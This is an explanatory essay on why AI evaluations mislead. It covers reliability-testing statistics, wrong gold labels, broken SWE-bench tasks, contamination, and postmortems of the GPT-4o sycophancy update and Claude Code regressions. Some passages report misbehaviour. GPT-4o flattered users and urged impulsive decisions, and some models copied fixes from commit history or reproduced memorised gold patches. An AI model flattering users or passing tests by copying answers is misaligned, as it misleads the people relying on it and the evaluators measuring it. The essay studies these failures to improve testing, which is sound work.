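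In their 1993 NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

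Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so some of the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

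Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar limit by a Bayesian route. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run without failure for a time t₀, should give it this probability of running for a further time t:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 300 payment records without a failure, there is roughly an even chance that the next 300 will include one.

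Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrinks to 16 days. Software can process invoices much faster than suppliers send them, but the test also has to establish whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program.

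Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests more practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that the doubt is then about whether the testing equipment and the oracle are reliable. For example, a grader that misses 40% of failures would raise the rule of three's bound from 3/n to 5/n. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can support, such as 1 in 10,000. That limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

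### What prior evidence adds

The main reply is that engineers already know how a system was designed and how similar ones performed, and this evidence can reduce the testing they need. But using it in a Bayesian calculation normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few experts could honestly provide one.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement of prior belief. In the example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an expert says only "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". Of all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence after the test.

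Suppose an engineer is 80% confident that the invoice system names the wrong supplier in fewer than 1 in 10,000 records, and the company wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 80% right at 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean records, the company's confidence is

0.8 × 0.9999^n / [0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n]

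The engineer's confidence reaches 95% after about 1,730 records, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three. If the engineer had started only 50% confident, it would have taken about 3,270, so fewer records are needed here because the prior belief is strong. The comparison with the rule of three is loose because only the Bayesian figure is a probability about the failure rate.

The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify such a belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that for self-driving cars, relatively high prior confidence could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount. Littlewood and Strigini are more sceptical about extreme claims. In their example, someone wants to show that a system will typically run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. The result would convince only a person who already more or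 less believed the claim. A good track record also provides limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and there was no earlier evidence about it, they put the chance of another success at 11/12. There is also no accepted way to measure whether the new product is similar enough to the old ones for the record to count.

That last difficulty arises when the company replaces its model. *Safety Case Templates* requires test evidence to come from the same version of the software, so 3,000 clean records from the old model don't count as tests of the new one. The company could treat them as prior evidence, but only if it had reason to think the new model would behave similarly on the company's documents.

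In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also suggest estimating the probability that a program has no faults, since good design and mathematical proof are more direct evidence of that than of a particular failure rate. This could work for a validator that adds two numbers, but it is much less promising for an AI system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect self-driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

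Another option is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on a failure rate nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred engineers from assuming safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and required them to provide separate protection. The company could likewise have a person approve any payment large enough to threaten the business.

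### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose the invoice system gets 30% of credit notes wrong and makes no other mistakes. Credit notes are 2% of the company's documents, so the overall failure rate is 0.6%. A random sample of 300 documents would contain about six credit notes and would show no failures about one time in six. In that case, the company would correctly conclude that the failure rate was under 1%.

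Then a large supplier starts issuing refunds, and credit notes rise to 10% of the documents. The overall failure rate is now 3%, three times the bound, although the AI system hasn't changed. The sample was random and the arithmetic was correct, but the bound applied to the old mix of documents. Testing 30,000 documents from that mix would have exposed the fault and measured the failure rate precisely, but a single rate for all documents would still have been wrong after the mix changed.

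Separate results for each kind of document are less affected by this change. Six clean credit notes support only the claim that the system gets fewer than about 39% of credit notes wrong, which would have given the company a reason not to rely on the overall bound. With 300 clean credit notes as well as 300 clean invoices, it could claim a failure rate under 1% for each kind, and those bounds wouldn't depend on how many of each arrived. A bound for credit notes would still depend on the credit notes themselves staying the same, so it wouldn't cover handwritten ones if the sample contained none. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that there was no known way to predict it from tests in a different one.

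## How often are the gold answers and the tests themselves wrong?

The calculations so far assume the clerks' 400 records are correct. But if a clerk misread an invoice, the grader will fail an AI system that reads it correctly.

Label errors are common in published test sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten well-known sets of images, texts and sounds, using an algorithm that compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged the doubtful ones. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged label (or a sample of them, in the two largest sets), and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors. At least 3.3% of all labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten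 digits to about 10% for a set of sketches, with 5.8% for ImageNet, the best-known set of photographs. These error rates are minimums, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

### What a 5% error rate does near the top

Suppose the clerks got 20 of their 400 records wrong, or 5%. A system that reads every invoice perfectly will disagree with those 20 records and score 95%. To score higher, a system has to repeat some of the clerks' mistakes. This might happen if a developer trained it on the clerks' older records, and the clerks sometimes entered the invoice date as the due date in both sets.

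| | Matches the 380 correct records | Matches the 20 wrong records | Score | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 380 | 0 | 95.0% | 100% |
| System trained on the clerks' records | 369 | 16 | 96.3% | 93.3% |

(The last figure assumes that the second system reads the other four invoices correctly.) The worse system comes out ahead. In general,

score = (1 − e)a + ew

where e is the share of gold answers that are wrong, a is the system's accuracy on the correctly labelled cases and w is the share of wrong answers that it reproduces. When e is 5%, differences in w can outweigh a gap in a of at most 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 percentage points. The errors therefore can't reverse the order of two systems whose accuracy on the correctly labelled cases is 60% and 80%, but they could reverse it at 94% and 98%.

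Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels in two image sets and found that the published model rankings held. But on the mislabelled images, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and gave the right answer less often. If the prevalence of mislabelled images in ImageNet had been 6% higher, a small model would have scored better than a larger one on the corrected labels.

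Wrong gold answers also account for a larger share of failures as a system improves. A system that gets 80% of the correctly labelled invoices right will fail about 96 of the 400 cases, 20 of them because the clerks' answers were wrong. At 99%, it will fail about 24, including the same 20.

### How a bug report becomes a test case

Coding problems usually have more than one right answer, so coding benchmarks grade each program by running tests. Those tests can be wrong in more ways than a label can.

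SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes, builds each case from an *issue*, a user's report of a bug or request for a feature, which programmers on a public software project have since resolved. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. When it has changed the code, the grader runs two groups of tests that the system never sees:

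- *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the problem
- *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both before and after the fix, and so catch changes that break something else

The system has to pass both groups. The human fix, called the gold patch, serves as the reference solution.

The programmer who wrote the tests wanted to check one particular fix, not other people's. For example, a user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, reported that it ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the project's programmers had chosen while discussing the fix. An AI system that saw only the user's report could hardly have guessed those words.

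OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove cases like this. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 cases, with three developers reviewing each case. They rated the problems they found from 0 to 3, and OpenAI dropped any case that at least one developer rated 2 or higher. In 38.3% of cases, at least one reviewer thought the description too vague, and in 61.1% at least one thought the tests might unfairly reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the cases and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the review had removed impossible ones.

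### The second audit of SWE-bench Verified

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were still faulty. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a larger audit, covering the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of the solution that the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, they tested functions that the description didn't ask for.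 Another 5.1% had other faults.

A task from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, shows how a test can reject good work. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of other programs. A user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that give the type of each variable, and asked for the diagram to show entries such as "a : String". The programmer who fixed this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests begin by importing that function by name, but the name appears nowhere in the user's request. If an AI system reads the type hints correctly but calls its function `read_hint`, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. The system then fails the task even if its diagrams are perfect.

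The tests for one task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, cover three issues that the original programmer fixed at once, but the task describes only one of them. OpenAI's models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a capable model, o3, kept failing them, and broken tests are one reason that happens. If none of the other 362 tasks had a fault, the rate for the full set would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, since the audit didn't cover those 362. A task that o3 solves reliably can't have a test that rejects every good solution, but it might have one that accepts bad ones.

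Even 16.4% is well above Brand and Denain's range. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, since six engineers are more likely than one or two to notice a fault. Judgement also matters, since three reviewers had already approved all of these tasks in 2024. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but it published examples that anyone can check, such as the Pylint task.

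### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tasks from the history of real projects. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers checked each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

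It sorted the faults into four main kinds:

- overly strict tests, which enforce details that the task doesn't specify
- underspecified tasks, which leave out requirements that the tests enforce
- misleading tasks, which point the system towards the wrong behaviour
- low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature

The first three problems mostly cause good work to fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for a single space when the hidden test expected two. Low-coverage tests raise the false-accept rate by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers considered low coverage the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness. Brand and Denain warn that code can pass its tests and still introduce new bugs, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing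 PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject many of the PRs that pass.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is surprisingly high if 30% of the tasks are broken. That means about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the system passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents identified as broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers identified. Some of those passes could be incomplete fixes that passed because the tests had low coverage, and others could be lucky guesses.

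According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because some models had copied the correct fix from the project's commit history, the record of changes to its code. After the firm replaced the benchmark, the overall score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Because the replacement is a different coding test, the new ranking doesn't establish how much copying had affected the old one.

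### Faults that appear only when systems improve

CORE-Bench asks an AI agent to reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from the paper's code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on it and later 95%, but faults in the test account for less than half of that rise. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) reports that the score rose from 42% to 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini changed the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. It then rose to 95% when the benchmark's team accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth.

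One of the grading faults came from a precaution. The team had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around the three results. If all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. In Anthropic's example, an answer of 96.12 failed because the reference answer was 96.124991….

When the team built the benchmark, the best systems scored about 20%, and few of their failures involved rounding. Opus 4.5 also solved some tasks by correct methods that nobody had anticipated. But the correction makes systems harder to compare, because only this entry on the benchmark's public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has a manually validated score. Comparing its 95% with the next system's 62% would therefore be unfair.

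A grader can also reward a system for disobeying its instructions. METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and some of its tasks asked for a solution that reached a stated score when the grader required a higher one. According to Anthropic, Claude lost marks for aiming at the stated score, while models that ignored it did better.

Mathematics benchmarks also contain many errors, even though a problem can have one provable answer. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs with funding from OpenAI, consists of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave the original estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers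 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the figure at 42% after human review. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the benchmark's errors "small but critical". Every model scored higher on the corrected version, but the ranking stayed similar. The old version was therefore nearly as good for finding out which model was best at maths, but it was badly misleading about how much of the benchmark was still beyond AI, because some of the problems that models "couldn't solve" were themselves faulty.

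### Contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is particularly exposed to it because the issues, fixes and later versions of the code are all public, and half of the issues in the Verified set date from 2020 or earlier.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1.

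To find out how common this was, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task, and had it question three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different approaches and draw out as much as it could. After each turn, an LLM judge rated how much task-specific information the other model had produced. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI then published. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the issue and the fix from only the task's ID number.

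This shows that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks. It doesn't measure how many points that exposure added to their scores, and a model that reveals nothing in 15 turns may still have seen the answer. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

Contamination does the most damage when a test is also too strict. The Pylint test requires a function named `get_annotation`, and nothing in the issue would lead a programmer to choose that name, so passing is better evidence that a model has memorised the fix than that it can program well. Top scores on the benchmark may then rise because models have had more exposure to the answers, and OpenAI thinks this was increasingly the case for SWE-bench Verified.

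Keeping the cases private is the most direct protection, and Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's problems. OpenAI also recommends password-protecting public test sets and honouring canary strings, unusual pieces of text that mark a document so that developers can exclude it from training. Neither method stops an agent from finding the answer during the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes preventing this by removing all later changes from the project's history and cutting off network access.

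The company's engineers could cause a similar problem on a small scale, even though its invoices aren't on the internet. If they copy ten gold invoices into the system's instructions as examples, those ten no longer measure how well the system reads invoices it hasn't seen.

### Answers that go out of date

A gold answer that was right when written can be wrong a year later. The ninth CORE-Bench task, the one the team removed, depended on a dataset at a web address that no longer worked, so no agent could have reproduced the result. Epoch likewise leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers, for instance when a test needs network access or the old code is incompatible with other software the task specifies.

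Developers have handled such tasks differently. GPT-5's reported score covered 477 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's covered 489, while later Anthropic models attempted all 500. Leaving out Epoch's 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. Epoch expects a far smaller effect, because 11 of the 16 had been solved in at least one earlier run.

Changes in facts, as well as in software, can make gold answers wrong. Anthropic warns that the right answers for research agents change as their source material does. Suppose the company used to count a 30-day payment term from the invoice date and now counts it from the day the invoice arrives. The clerks' due dates were right under the old rule, but a system that follows the new rule will fail if it is tested against them.

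Correcting a gold answer creates a new version of the dataset, so earlier scores may no longer be comparable with later ones. If a team has kept the original outputs, it can regrade them against the corrected answers without rerunning the old system.

### Finding the errors, and what it costs

Human review takes a lot of work, even when software first narrows down the cases:

| Audit | Cases that people reviewed | Reviewers per case | Total reviews |
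|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Northcutt and colleagues) | 5,440 | 5 | 27,200 |
| SWE-bench, 2024 (OpenAI) | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 (OpenAI) | 138 | at least 6 | at least 828 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 2026 (OpenAI) | 286 | 5 | 1,430 |

The most efficient way to check gold answers is to start with the cases where a good system disagrees with them. Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm cut the number of ImageNet photographs that people had to check from 50,000 to 5,440, and more than half of those 5,440 had wrong labels. The CORE-Bench team needed only three days to validate Carlini's results, because a strong agent had left few failures to examine.

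AI agents can now do much of the first review of benchmark tasks. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, they found most of the broken tasks, but their figure for low-coverage tests was less than half the engineers'. The engineers judged each task before seeing the agents' analysis, which made their review more independent.

Building a new benchmark takes much more work. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, claims in *Introducing FrontierCode* that open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the benchmark's tasks. At 40 hours each, 500 tasks would take 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person.

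Checking only the failures can raise a system's score but never lower it. When the system and the gold answer are wrong in the same way, the case counts as a pass and nobody looks at it. An audit therefore also needs to check a random sample of the passes.

This is practical for the company, whose system disagrees with the clerks on 40 of the 400 invoices. A third clerk could reread those 40, plus 60 chosen at random from the other 360, without first seeing the system's answer or the original clerk's. At two minutes each, that would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the clerk found no errors among the 60, the rule of three would put the error rate in the 360 below about 5%, so up to 18 of those records could still be wrong.

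## Why did users find failures that the tests had missed?

A gold dataset whose answers are all correct can still miss a fault, because it covers only the cases and qualities that someone chose to include. Three postmortems, one from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, describe changes that got through the companies' checks and then drew complaints from users.

### OpenAI, April 2025: a model that agreed too much

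OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

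Before a release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

- offline evaluations, which score the model on fixed datasets covering maths, coding, chat and personality
- hands-on sessions with expert testers, known as "vibe checks"
- safety evaluations, mostly concerned with harm by malicious users
- an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with other users'

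The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no bad score to weigh against the good ones, and it released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had been in use for about five days.

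The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, so a version that earned them by flattery would do well in both training and testing. Each rating also covers only one reply, so it can miss flattery that pleases a user at first but may irritate them days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failure, acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

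OpenAI and some of its employees disagree about how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it's hard to know how much weight the doubts deserved at the time.

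Restoring the previous version didn't remove the problem either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and the restored version, from late March, was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose the restored version's gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test that compares a new version with the current one can't reveal a fault that both share.

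OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems with personality or other behaviour, even when A/B results look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Sycophancy could already be measured, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* mentions another by an independent developer, Tim Duffy.

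*GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes results from OpenAI's new tests. On a fixed set of messages that might elicit sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, a fall of 64% (lower is better). In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, so in this case the fixed set gave a reasonable idea of the change in live use. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance. The May postmortem had described emotional reliance as a research topic that was not yet part of the release process.

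### Anthropic, August and September 2025: three bugs in the servers

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models, not in the models themselves. Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small "canary" group. Users still began reporting worse responses in early August. The first reports looked like the usual mix of complaints, so Anthropic did not investigate until late that month.

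The first bug appeared on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4, at first 0.8%, started going to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. These servers gave worse answers to short requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it took two more weeks to reach every platform.

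The second bug came from a faulty configuration on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English question might get an answer containing Thai or Chinese characters. It affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, by Willison's count, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

A workaround had hidden the third bug for months. When a model writes text, the servers have to find its most probable next tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable one. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes dropped that token at this setting. Engineers added the workaround for this case.

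In August 2025 the engineers traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Two operations could therefore give different results for which token was most probable, and that token could disappear. The engineers rewrote the code to fix this and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

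Removing the December workaround exposed a different fault that it had also been masking. To save time, the software found the most probable tokens by an approximate method, which was supposed to be inaccurate only about the least likely of them. With certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, the method returned completely wrong results. For the total on the Marlow invoice, the digit 1 had a probability of 0.90 once the schema had ruled out everything but numbers. If the software drops the 1, the model has to start the total with another digit, and the record still passes its format check.

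Engineers had trouble reproducing the bug because it depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. They rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

### How a real fault can disappear into an average

Anthropic blames its reliance on noisy evaluations for much of the delay. If Sonnet 4 normally got 80% of a set of tasks right but only 40% when its requests were misrouted (Anthropic hasn't published the real figures), misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average by about 0.3 percentage points. By the formula for separate samples, detecting that drop would take about 250,000 cases before the change and as many after it. In the worst hour, the average would fall by 6.4 points, and detecting that would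 take about 680 cases before and 680 after. If engineers had sent the same tasks to each type of server, about 20 tasks would have been enough to expose the fault.

Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a line of code, a coding agent may see the error message, correct the line and still pass the test. The evaluation then records a success, though a user watching would have seen something odd. Grading only the result is usually sensible, but here it could hide the stray character.

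Anthropic's privacy rules made the investigation harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Detailed reports from users helped Anthropic find the bugs, according to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). Afterwards Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters, began work on tools to investigate complaints without exposing private conversations, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

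### Anthropic, March and April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes another set of overlapping faults. These were in Claude Code, the product built around the model, and Anthropic was able to confirm immediately that the servers were working properly this time. The improvements made in 2025 covered Claude Code less well.

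The first change came on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its own tests, results had been slightly worse at medium effort and waits much shorter. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April. Anthropic had detected the loss in its evaluations but misjudged how much users would mind it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three changes, which isn't quite right for this one.

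The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make resuming old sessions cheaper. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, where the model can see on later turns why it made an edit. The servers keep recently processed text in a cache to avoid processing it again, but they clear it after a period without activity. When a user came back after more than an hour, the text would need processing again anyway, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point.

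A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn. Say a programmer asks Claude to fix the way a program reads dates, goes to lunch for 90 minutes and then continues. The first message after lunch removes the old reasoning, as planned, but each later message also removes all the reasoning except the latest block. Claude can still see that it changed a file, but it has less and less record of why. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made strange tool choices. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

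The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product as a user would), automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. To find the bug, a test had to simulate an hour's gap and then send at least two more messages, because with only one the faulty version would have behaved as intended.

Two unrelated changes also made the bug harder to find. One was an experiment that ran only on Anthropic's internal version. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after release.

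Anthropic calls idle sessions a "corner case", but Willison (2026) used them routinely. In a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, he said he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time working in old sessions than in new ones. He is one heavy user, but a gold dataset sampled from real sessions would have contained some like his.

The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final answers unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, and Anthropic released the change with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and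 Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

A drop in one evaluation out of many can happen by chance. With 20 independent evaluations and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, at least one would show a "significant" drop about 64% of the time. The same result in two models makes chance less likely, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations or cases, and detecting a drop of about this size can take thousands of cases. Withdrawing one line of a prompt has so little downside that acting on uncertain evidence was reasonable.

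Some users collected their own evidence. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it first. But because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints together looked like a vague, general decline.

Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version, and that it will test every change to the system prompt with a broad set of evaluations for each model and measure the effect of each line of the prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable will get a longer trial and a gradual release. Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When engineers gave that tool the faulty change and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. The engineers already knew the change contained a bug, though,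 and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the tool raises on good changes.

### Which tool could have caught each failure?

Users found failures that the tests had missed for five reasons: nobody measured the relevant quality, the tests lacked the conditions needed to trigger the failure, the effect was smaller than the noise, the tested system differed from the live one, or people trusted a metric over a warning. Several failures had more than one cause.

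| Failure | Why it got through | Tool that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Quality never measured; warning overruled | Gold dataset of messages that invite flattery |
| Misrouted requests | Live routing not tested; effect initially smaller than the noise | Validator that matches each request to the right kind of server |
| Stray characters | Effect too rare to affect scores clearly | Validator for unexpected scripts |
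| Dropped tokens | Necessary conditions absent from the tests | Postmortem-derived test from December 2024 |
| Lower reasoning effort | Known loss accepted in exchange for speed | None, since the tests had found it |
| Lost reasoning in idle sessions | Condition absent; internal version differed | Validator on the conversation history |
| Limit on length of answers | First set of evaluations too narrow or too noisy | Larger and broader gold dataset |

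Validators could have caught more of these failures than the companies' emphasis on evaluations suggests. The three in the table would work without the right answer to a user's question. The check on idle sessions, for instance, would only need to confirm that reasoning from the previous turn was still there. Such rules take little compute, so they could run on every request, and a fault that affects 0.8% of traffic would trigger thousands of alarms in a busy service. The rule for stray characters would need an exception for users who ask for a translation into Thai.

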